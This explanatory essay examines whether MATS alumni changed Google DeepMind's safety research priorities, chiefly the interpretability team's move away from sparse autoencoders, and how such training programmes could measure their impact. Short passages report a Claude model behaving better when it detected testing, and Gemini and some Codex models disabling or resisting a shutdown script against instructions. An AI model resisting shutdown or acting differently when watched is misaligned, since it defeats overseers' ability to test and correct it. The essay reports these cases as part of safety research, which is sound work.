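3. The lab's work changed in that direction because of the argument.

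This strict test excludes people who joined in full agreement with the lab and changed their minds a year later, as well as ideas the lab picked up from published papers. It is also hard to apply from outside because most arguments within a company stay private. The lack of a public example is therefore usually weak evidence that there were no private ones, but it is stronger evidence when a team has explained at length why it changed direction, as the interpretability team has.

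### How a new hire could change the team's priorities

Most members of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team choose their own projects but have to convince Rohin Shah that the work is worthwhile. Shah guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, counting his influence through formal authority, people he had persuaded, and people who deferred to him. He attributed the rest to a mixture of everyone else's views, which he found hard to spell out.

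The number was made up, but it gives a sense of a newcomer's position. If Shah had half the influence on a team of 30 to 50 people, everyone else would have 1–2% each on average. A new hire with an objection can have much more influence than that by persuading Shah, but will struggle even to start a project if they can't persuade him.

Changing Gemini itself involves many more people. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Neel Nanda said that different people in a large company have authority over different things and each protects their own, so it's a mistake to think of the company as a single decision-maker with one aim. He used to assume that somebody was already working on any safety measure that would make the company money, and that nobody would allow any other kind. He now thinks this was badly wrong, because staff are busy and nobody has the job of looking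 for every missed opportunity, so a safety team can get things done just by noticing that they need doing.

According to Nanda, the people who decide what goes into a frontier model want to know whether a technique solves a problem they care about, whether it harms performance, how much computing it needs, and how hard it is to build in. A classifier that reads the model's output is fairly easy to add. A technique that alters the model's internal calculations means changing code that many other teams use, and those teams may resist even if it needs very little extra computing. Nanda advises researchers to find a use for the technique that other teams already want, and to write the code themselves so that those teams only have to accept it.

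This process suits some objections much better than others. A new hire who thinks a monitor misses an important kind of misbehaviour can build a better one and offer it to the Gemini teams, but someone who thinks the company shouldn't train its next model at all can't pursue that objection by submitting code.

### What sparse autoencoders were meant to do

The interpretability team gave up its main goal in 2025, and Arthur Conmy, Josh Engels and Callum McDougall helped write the explanation. If former scholars have changed the lab's views on anything, this decision is a likely example.

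As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The model's concepts seem to be in there somewhere, but a single number rarely corresponds to a single concept. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes the activations using a large dictionary of "latents", of which only a few are active at a time. Ideally each latent stands for something a person would recognise, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The autoencoder then tries to rebuild the original activations from the active latents. In a version that the team had developed, training minimises roughly this quantity:

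Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

Here x is the original list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt one, and λ sets how heavily training penalises extra latents. An autoencoder with a lower loss rebuilds the activations more accurately or with fewer latents. That doesn't guarantee that the latents are the concepts the model uses, or that they are useful for anything.

The team spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders on measures like these, hoping that a good enough autoencoder would give researchers a readable account of whatever concepts the model was using. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an introductory talk that July, Nanda (2024) still described the field's job as learning to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside models.

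### A test on harmful requests

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported what happened when the team tried to use autoencoders for a practical task, detecting harmful requests from users. Conmy and McDougall were among the eight authors, as were Nanda and Shah.

The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples which weighted sum of the activations separates harmful requests from harmless ones. The team expected the probe to do well on requests similar to its training examples. They thought the autoencoder might do better on unfamiliar ones, because a classifier built from a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn accidental features of the training data.

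They used a version of Gemma 2, one of Google's openly available models, and 4,046 training examples. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get a model to comply. Some examples contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as asking how many words were in the text. The team then tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless requests that hadn't appeared in training.

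The linear probe scored above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. A classifier using a single latent couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 latents could, and it also did well on new examples of the same kind, but it did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

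Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. Scores fell by less than 0.003 on familiar examples but by about 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder evidently discarded some of the information the probes needed.

The autoencoders did prove useful in one respect, by revealing that only the harmless training examples included questions. The harmful ones were all instructions, so a classifier could have relied on question marks instead of detecting harm. The team fixed this before running the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too and made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders. However, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could also catch this kind of flaw.

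One reader objected that the task favoured the probe. If researchers already have clean labelled examples of a concept, a linear probe is close to the ideal tool. An autoencoder might find the model's own representation of harm, which could differ slightly from the one in the labels. The reader thought it would be more damning if autoencoders failed to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it was about to refuse a request. Smith and colleagues had themselves become unsure whether even a perfect autoencoder should outperform a probe on this task. Their experiment is good evidence that autoencoders were a poor way to detect a concept researchers could already name, but it leaves open how well they reveal things nobody thought to look for.

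The team called the result disheartening, but said it wouldn't have changed direction because of that result alone. Other groups had also reported disappointing results when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from a model or steer its behaviour. The team reasoned that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find tasks where they clearly beat simpler methods. It stopped prioritising research on them but kept them as one tool among many. Later evidence supports the decision. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and three of the four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

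### From reverse-engineering to pragmatic interpretability

Eight months later, the team applied the same reasoning to its overall purpose. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and five colleagues announced that they had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. They would instead work on the problems that seemed most important for making AGI go well and where their skills gave them an advantage, whether or not the work looked like interpretability.

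Under this approach, a project has a "North Star", meaning a goal that matters for safety, and a proxy task, meaning a measurable test on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. Researchers try the simplest methods first. They can still follow their curiosity, but the team aims to find out within about two weeks whether an idea is working, and to drop it if there's no sign that it is.

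The team's favourite example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misbehaviour in the company's alignment tests, because it could often detect that it was being tested. Researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations during tests and during conversations with real users, and subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The method was cruder than an autoencoder, but it partly restored the safety test's usefulness.

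In one of the team's own cases, Gemini learned while solving maths problems that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers didn't need to examine the model's internals, because they read its chain of thought and found that it seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they told it that shutdown came before everything else, it always complied. The research group Palisade found that the same fix didn't fully work on some Codex models, which still occasionally resisted.

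The team accepted the claim that it was pursuing the wrong goal, which is clearly a criticism. The origin of that claim still has to be shown.

### Hires, the team leader or the experiments

Former scholars did a lot of the work behind the change. Conmy helped to train the autoencoders, run the harmful-request test and debug its data, and he wrote one of the jailbreaks. McDougall worked on the training and on measuring whether people can understand the latents. But neither seems to have joined the lab as a critic. Both had previously studied how particular components of small language models work, which is close to the kind of reverse-engineering the team later gave up.

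The 2025 announcement credits Conmy with one idea, a definition of the field that distinguishes using a model's internals from aiming to understand the model. The team had concentrated on projects that did both and now welcomes projects that do either. The definition helped the team describe its new scope, but there's no sign that Conmy brought it with him or that it caused the change.

Engels comes closest to having brought criticism into the lab's research. In February 2025, while Engels was at MIT, he and Kantamneni released the first version of their study, which compared classifiers based on autoencoders with simpler ones across many datasets. The classifiers based on autoencoders rarely performed better. Engels had therefore published evidence against a central part of the lab's research before he joined, and he then helped write the case for the team's new direction.

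The order of events is a problem for this explanation, though. The month after the study came out, the lab announced that it was putting less effort into autoencoders and cited the study as one of its reasons. Nanda and another member of his team, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, also co-wrote the published version. The lab therefore had Engels's evidence before it hired him. He had not set out to attack the method, either. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), the researchers say they were repeatedly fooled by promising results that vanished when they found a stronger method to compare with, and that they "really wanted SAEs to win!"

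Nanda's own doubts go back further. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the team's announcement, Nanda (2025) said he hadn't learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving scores without knowing what they meant. His research became more productive when he began asking what autoencoders could be used for. In an earlier public conversation, *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Clymer and Nanda (2025) discussed how these doubts led to the harmful-request test. Nanda had become pessimistic that any autoencoder would perfectly decipher a model, but he hoped an imperfect one might still be useful, and the team ran the test to find out.

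Nanda changed his mind gradually. In December 2024 he gave a workshop talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (Nanda, 2024), on the evidence for autoencoders and their biggest problems. His posts that month included one on a benchmark for comparing autoencoders and one on a better design. In July 2025 he told 80,000 Hours that he had moved from "idealistic ambition to optimistic pragmatism". He had once thought there was a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now thought there was a high chance that it would be a medium one.

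The team ran the test because he had doubts, then moved on because of the results. It could have made both decisions without a new hire arguing for anything.

In its announcement, the team also thanks Shah for "being right about many of these points well before we were". Well before the team announced its new approach, Shah wanted interpretability to be useful. Early in 2025, one of his goals for the year was to have safeguards based on a model's internals that beat the alternatives in practice, even if they were only cheaper or faster. The team names nine other people who had made similar points earlier. They include Buck Shlegeris, Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt, who did not work at companies building AGI, and Been Kim, who leads another interpretability team at Google DeepMind.

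Since Google makes products, it might also have pushed the team towards useful work. The authors deny this and say they have a lot of freedom to pursue long-term goals. A company's employees would probably say so whether or not it was true, but their denial is more believable because outsiders with no stake in Gemini had reached similar conclusions. The pragmatic approach also has followers beyond the lab. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on it.

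The most likely account is that Shah and several outsiders had the idea first, Nanda came to share it during 2024 and 2025, and the experiments made it hard to reject. Conmy and McDougall deserve credit for helping to run a fair test of a method their team had put a lot of work into. That takes some independence, but it doesn't count as bringing in criticism from outside. Their part in the episode is much better evidence that MATS supplies capable researchers than that it supplies critics.

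### What the lab could learn from scholars it didn't hire

Scholars can also influence a lab without joining it, because their mentors see their results. The interpretability team says it formed its views by combining lessons from many research projects. Nanda had mentored about 50 people by 2025, and some of the projects that changed his mind may well have been theirs, though the team doesn't say which projects mattered.

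Daniel Tan's experience shows how this could happen. Tan took part in the training phase of Nanda's stream for summer 2024, after committing fully to autoencoders. He and a partner tried to use them to trace how a model's components work together. They saw some encouraging signs, but Tan concluded that existing autoencoders might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about those interactions. A mentor who sees several projects end this way has good reason to lower his expectations, even if no scholar argues with him. However, there's no public evidence that Tan's project had this effect on Nanda.

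A participant in MATS in 2023 said in a comment on the March 2025 results that their group had already compared several simple ways of finding a concept in a model's activations. According to the participant, subtracting the average activations for one class of examples from the average for another had worked very well for classifying text and for changing the model's behaviour. The group's results appeared only as a single figure in a longer paper and seem to have gone largely unnoticed. The participant thought they should have had more attention.

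This is weak evidence that the lab ignored a warning. The group hadn't tested autoencoders, which were only just becoming popular. It had also found that linear probes mostly learned accidental patterns, whereas the lab's probes later did very well on unfamiliar examples. But the lab spent much of 2024 on a technique before comparing it carefully with simple alternatives. People at MATS had been studying those alternatives the year before, but a mentor can only pass on results he has heard about and thinks are important.

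### A critic who came as a mentor

Alex Turner might look like a counterexample, because he has challenged a standard account of how alignment could fail and was working at Google DeepMind by 2024. He has argued that researchers are wrong to assume an AI system will want the reward used to train it. In his view, reward strengthens some of the system's habits and weakens others, and the system need not care about reward.

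But Turner was already an established researcher when the lab hired him, and he has taken part in MATS as a mentor. His career is some evidence that holding an unusual view doesn't rule out a job at the lab, but it isn't evidence that a newcomer can bring one in through MATS, since most scholars don't have the reputation he had. If anything, he can use the programme to pass his ideas from the lab to scholars.

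### Criticisms that no hire is known to have brought in

One commenter on the interpretability team's announcement criticised its new direction. They argued that researchers who ask how each project will reduce risk, or whether it will prove useful within ten years, steer themselves away from the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. The commenter thought much of AI safety had settled for small improvements and no longer tried to solve misalignment, though they later clarified that pragmatic interpretability was more principled than the work they had most in mind.

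Others replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements, and that these could substantially reduce the risk from AI. Another commenter worried that open-ended curiosity had driven AI development for decades and so helped create the danger.

The team accepts part of the criticism. Its members think some of the field should do curiosity-driven science, though they disagree about how much. They still believe most interpretability researchers would do more good by becoming more practical. No one has reported that a former scholar brought the disagreement into the team or that it has changed what the team does.

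Shah's team also faces critics who think safety researchers at labs make AI more capable. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that this complaint makes little sense, because safety research aims to make models do what people want, and companies can sell that. He thinks people should ask whether a project helps safety more than it helps capabilities in general. He said safety work that doesn't advance capabilities at all is probably bad safety work, with exceptions such as testing models for dangerous abilities. Someone who believes that useful safety research speeds up a dangerous race would disagree with much of what the lab does and might never apply, especially as the lab says it wants people who are enthusiastic about its approach. No known hire from MATS has publicly argued that useful safety research speeds up such a race.

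Another commenter on the 2025 announcement had left interpretability out of a list of unsolved problems in machine learning safety because of doubts about it, and thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. That is easy to say afterwards, and the lab hasn't given up on interpretability, but people outside had argued against complete reverse-engineering for years before the team stopped pursuing it. A persuasive critic on the team might have convinced it to stop sooner, but Shah had already been making some of the same points from a far more senior position than any new hire would have had.

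In July 2026 the lab admitted that it had probably been late to useful work on present systems, which is a different mistake. Farquhar and Shah gave the example of research inspired by the persona selection model, the theory that training picks out and refines one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. Anyone who joined before 2026 believing that the team was neglecting present systems had a criticism worth hearing.

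Conmy is again the most plausible candidate. In 2025 he led the applied interpretability team and was already working on Google's products, and Nanda gave him "massive credit" when describing what Nanda had learned from that work. This was well before Farquhar and Shah's admission, so a former scholar was leading some of the lab's work on present systems while the wider team still focused mostly on future ones.

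It is unclear whether Conmy changed the wider team's mind. No public source shows that he held this view before he joined, or that he pressed it on Shah. Farquhar and Shah say they created the team's newer areas, including its work on aligning current Gemini models, in response to increased capabilities. That explanation is believable, since the models had changed a great deal, but somebody on the team could still have argued for the change earlier, and Farquhar and Shah don't say whether anyone did.

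## What would have happened without the programme

Arthur Conmy was already an experienced researcher when he joined Neel Nanda's stream, so he might well have reached Google DeepMind without MATS. If he hadn't, the lab might have hired someone just as good, or picked up his ideas from papers and conversation. Whether MATS changed his career is therefore a separate question from whether it changed how well the post was filled or which ideas reached the lab.

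MATS now reports that 75% of people who took part before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security. This figure doesn't show how many of them would be doing this work without the programme.

The answer also depends on whether we imagine removing the programme or the mentor. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda reports that Conmy and Josh Engels, another experienced recruit, both say he added a fair amount of value. That is evidence that Nanda's mentoring helped them, but he could have mentored either of them without MATS. A beginner with no papers would have had much more trouble getting his attention, so MATS probably made more difference to the beginners in his stream than to Conmy or Engels.

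### What alumni reported in 2024

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, published that October, 78% of the 72 respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS.

MATS pooled those two answers, which makes the result very hard to interpret. Suppose "possibly" means a 20% chance that the paper wouldn't exist and "probably" means a 75% chance (both numbers are invented). MATS would then have been responsible for about 16% of the papers if everyone in the 78% had answered "possibly", and about 59% if they had all answered "probably". Respondents were also guessing what would have happened without MATS, and their guesses were about their papers rather than their careers.

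One in ten alumni said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

The missing replies also make the result uncertain. Of the 72 people who answered the survey, about 56 (78%) were working on alignment, alone or at an organisation. The 46% response rate implies that about 157 people were eligible, so the true share could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were.

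In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni also said they would have taken part without a stipend. An evaluation specialist who reviewed the figures in 2026 thought this might be the survey's most significant finding. People that motivated are the most likely to have found their own way into alignment research, so MATS may be reporting the results of good selection as its effect on them. That worry is reasonable, but someone might also offer to work unpaid because they have no other way to get a good mentor, so their answer is only weak evidence that they would have succeeded elsewhere.

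Ryan Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was working on an updated impact analysis. It doesn't appear to have published one yet.

### An audit of 17 programmes

The same specialist, who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of the programmes, audited 17 of them, including MATS, SPAR, LASR Labs, ARENA and Astra. None had published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had defined its measures of success before a cohort began. The specialist considered MATS one of the most transparent of the 17. All of the programmes score their applicants numerically, reject most of them and keep their contact details, so they could form a comparison group from the applicants they rejected.

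AI Safety Camp, a shorter programme that introduces people to the field, commissioned an outside assessment from Arb Research. Arb surveyed and tracked the camp's participants, and estimated in January 2024 that 5–10% of them plausibly became safety researchers who otherwise wouldn't have joined the field. Arb looked for a similar estimate for MATS and couldn't find one. The camp's figure is a poor substitute because MATS takes people who are further along and gives them much more support.

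In his response to Arb, Kidd said that MATS emphasises acceleration over conversion. Training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. He thought that without MATS, junior researchers would apply for funding, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. In reply to the 2026 audit, he said that MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants, who would presumably go somewhere better if they could, since a full-time job at a safety organisation has more prestige.

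That is a good reason to think MATS was the best option its scholars had at the time, but it doesn't show how long they would have taken to find another. If the aim is to save time, the most useful number would be the months saved before a scholar's first job. The auditor pointed out that the time to a first job is easy to observe for both accepted and rejected applicants.

Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had made several highly detailed investigations of MATS's impact but never published them. A member of its staff confirms in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that it funds MATS. Its continued support suggests that it liked what it found, but outsiders can't check whether it compared scholars with people who didn't take part. A funder mainly chooses between grants, so it could reasonably decide that MATS was the best one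 available even if most scholars would have reached the field eventually without it.

Kidd agreed that analysis by a capable independent team would be better than analysis by a programme or its funder. He doubted that such a team would be easy to assemble, because the benefit that matters, a lower risk of catastrophe, cannot be observed directly and takes scarce expertise to judge. He would pay for the work himself if not for the obvious conflict of interest. His objection is convincing for an estimate of reduced risk, but finding out how many rejected applicants later joined Google DeepMind requires little more than basic record-keeping and time.

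### Comparing applicants on either side of a cutoff

The auditor proposed a regression discontinuity design, a standard method in economics for estimating the effect of something people receive only if they score above a cutoff. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff should be almost equally good, so if their careers differ sharply, the programme is the likely cause. Some evidence suggests that small differences in such scores mean little. When a senior researcher reassessed 60 junior safety researchers, the changes from the initial ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. The researcher had initially rated one of the two strongest performers below average.

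A programme could run the study on past applicants as follows:

1. Choose an outcome, such as working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, and register the plan publicly before looking at any data.
2. Get the old application scores and identify the cutoff. The programme would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using them in this way.
3. Have someone who doesn't know who got in look up what each person did next, using public profiles.
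4. Estimate how far the success rate jumps at the cutoff, after allowing for its gradual rise with the score.

A simple version of the last step fits this equation:

Success = a + b × (score − cutoff) + τ × admitted

Here "admitted" is 1 for people who got in and 0 for everyone else. The b term accounts for better applicants tending to do better anyway, and τ is the estimated effect of the programme.

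In an invented example, a programme has a cutoff score of 70. Forty applicants scored just above it and got in, and another 40 scored just below it and didn't. After 18 months, 24 of the first group (60%) and 18 of the second (45%) work full-time on AI safety, a gap of 15 percentage points. If the groups' average scores are two points apart, and each extra point normally goes with a success rate 2.5 percentage points higher, the score difference accounts for 5 of the 15 percentage points. The programme's estimated effect is the remaining 10.

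With only 80 people, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points, so chance could easily explain it. A study would need about 170 people on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large, and more to separate the programme's effect from the slope. The auditor therefore suggested pooling applicants from several programmes.

A single stream of eight scholars is too small to show whether the programme made a difference. Suppose Nanda compared the four weakest people he accepted with the four strongest he turned away, and three of the accepted group reached a lab while none of the others did. Even if those three would have reached a lab regardless of whether he accepted them, there would be a one in seven chance of all three falling in the same group. Some of the people he turns away also benefit from his exploration phase, which would make the programme's effect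 even harder to detect.

A further problem at MATS is that its central score mostly determines which applicants mentors see, not who gets in. For summer 2026, only about one in six of the applicants mentors saw received an offer, and the rate was probably lower near the cutoff. If it was one in 20 there, and a place on MATS raised someone's chance of a safety career by 20 percentage points, applicants just above the cutoff would be only one percentage point more likely to have a safety career than those just below, a difference too small for any realistic sample to detect. MATS would do better to compare the last people its mentors accepted with those on the waiting list.

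Even a large study would reveal most about borderline applicants. Someone who had worked on the training programme ML4Good objected that such programmes exist mainly for the few best participants, who may do more good than everyone else combined. The auditor replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That may be true, but this study design can't test it. Conmy and Engels were probably far from the cutoff, so the study would reveal little about people like those Google DeepMind is known to have hired.

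Another reader suggested that MATS choose among its best applicants by lottery for one round. Kidd objected that AGI might be only a few years away and that a slightly worse cohort would waste the top mentors' time. The mentors are volunteers who insist on choosing their own scholars, and the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants. MATS made its decisions for summer 2024 more than two years ago, so those results have already appeared.

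### Whether someone equally good would have got the post

Suppose we knew that a scholar wouldn't have joined Google DeepMind without MATS. The team would still have gained only the difference between that scholar and whoever it would have hired instead:

Gain to the team = p × (v − r)

The gain is p × (v − r), where p is the chance that the scholar would not have joined without MATS, v is the value of the scholar's work, and r is the value of the replacement's work, or zero if the post would have stayed empty. With invented numbers, if p is 0.4, v is 10 and r is 8, the gain is 0.8, but it is 4 if the post would have stayed empty. The gain therefore depends heavily on what the lab is short of.

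The team probably isn't short of junior applicants. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), Weronika Żurek expected research fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026. Kidd has estimated that the whole field has the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers, so one year's graduates would equal at least half the field's workforce. Some people do more than one fellowship, and most graduates may be less able than MATS scholars, but a lab that missed out on one promising beginner should usually be able to find another.

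People who can supervise beginners are much scarcer than beginners. John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS in late 2025, and concluded that a lack of senior researchers was a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so organisations wait for recruits who need little supervision. Some interviewees found three-month fellowships too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision.

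Google's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), an advert for a post in London, asks for at least three years' experience in software development, machine learning engineering or machine learning research, as well as experience with research teams. A new graduate whose only research experience was at MATS wouldn't meet the stated minimum.

If the field is mainly short of senior mentors, MATS also takes up some of their limited time. A Google DeepMind researcher who mentors a scholar has less time to supervise colleagues, though the scholar may later be able to supervise others.

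Some of the larger organisations in Teichman's interviews had the capacity to grow but weren't allowed to, because of how their headcount was allocated. He didn't name them, but if Google DeepMind's safety team were in that position, each scholar it hired would fill a place that somebody else would otherwise have got. In July 2026, Farquhar and Shah advertised multiple roles across all the team's areas of work, but they didn't say how many.

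Departures also create vacancies, even on a team that isn't allowed to grow. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs* (2026) described a string of prominent departures, while OpenAI's research and engineering staff had been growing by roughly 97% a year. Both describe whole companies, so the safety team may have fared better or worse. Losing experienced people would make it harder to supervise new ones.

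Posts can also stay empty even when there are plenty of applicants. One organisation interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a 2026 study of experienced people trying to change careers, received 670 applications for a single role. Yet positions stayed open for months, and some organisations said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Most of this evidence concerns career-changers rather than junior researchers, and it isn't specific to labs. If Google DeepMind's safety team is equally cautious, a scholar who meets its standard might fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

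A MATS scholar is more likely to add something in a research role than in an implementation role, which involves building safety methods into products. Teichman found that labs mostly fill implementation roles with engineers they already employ. As the safety team shifts towards production, Google can therefore staff more of the team's work with its own engineers.

The scholars who would add most to the team are therefore experienced, independent researchers, who are also the most likely to have joined it without MATS. Beginners need the programme more, but the lab could replace them more easily. MATS could still make a large difference for a strong researcher whom nobody at the lab knows. Teichman found that employers trust direct experience of working with someone, or a colleague's endorsement, more than interviews or publications. A mentor at the lab can provide both, so the team may make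 a better hire even if MATS taught that person very little.

### Whether the idea would have arrived anyway

An idea can reach the lab without the person who had it joining, as Redwood Research's work on AI control did. Engels's evidence against sparse autoencoders also reached the lab before he joined.

Even so, the lab might have missed some ideas without MATS, because the programme also produces papers. Many alumni believe some of those papers wouldn't exist otherwise. If they're right, the lab may have learned things from MATS scholars it never hired.

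The clearest claims about MATS's effect concern new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn has said that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland was more cautious about Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. He thought something like its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later. Both founders are describing their own careers, and neither claims to have changed Google DeepMind's plans. But if the lab has taken up an idea from Apollo's published research, MATS deserves some of the credit, even though the lab didn't hire Hobbhahn.
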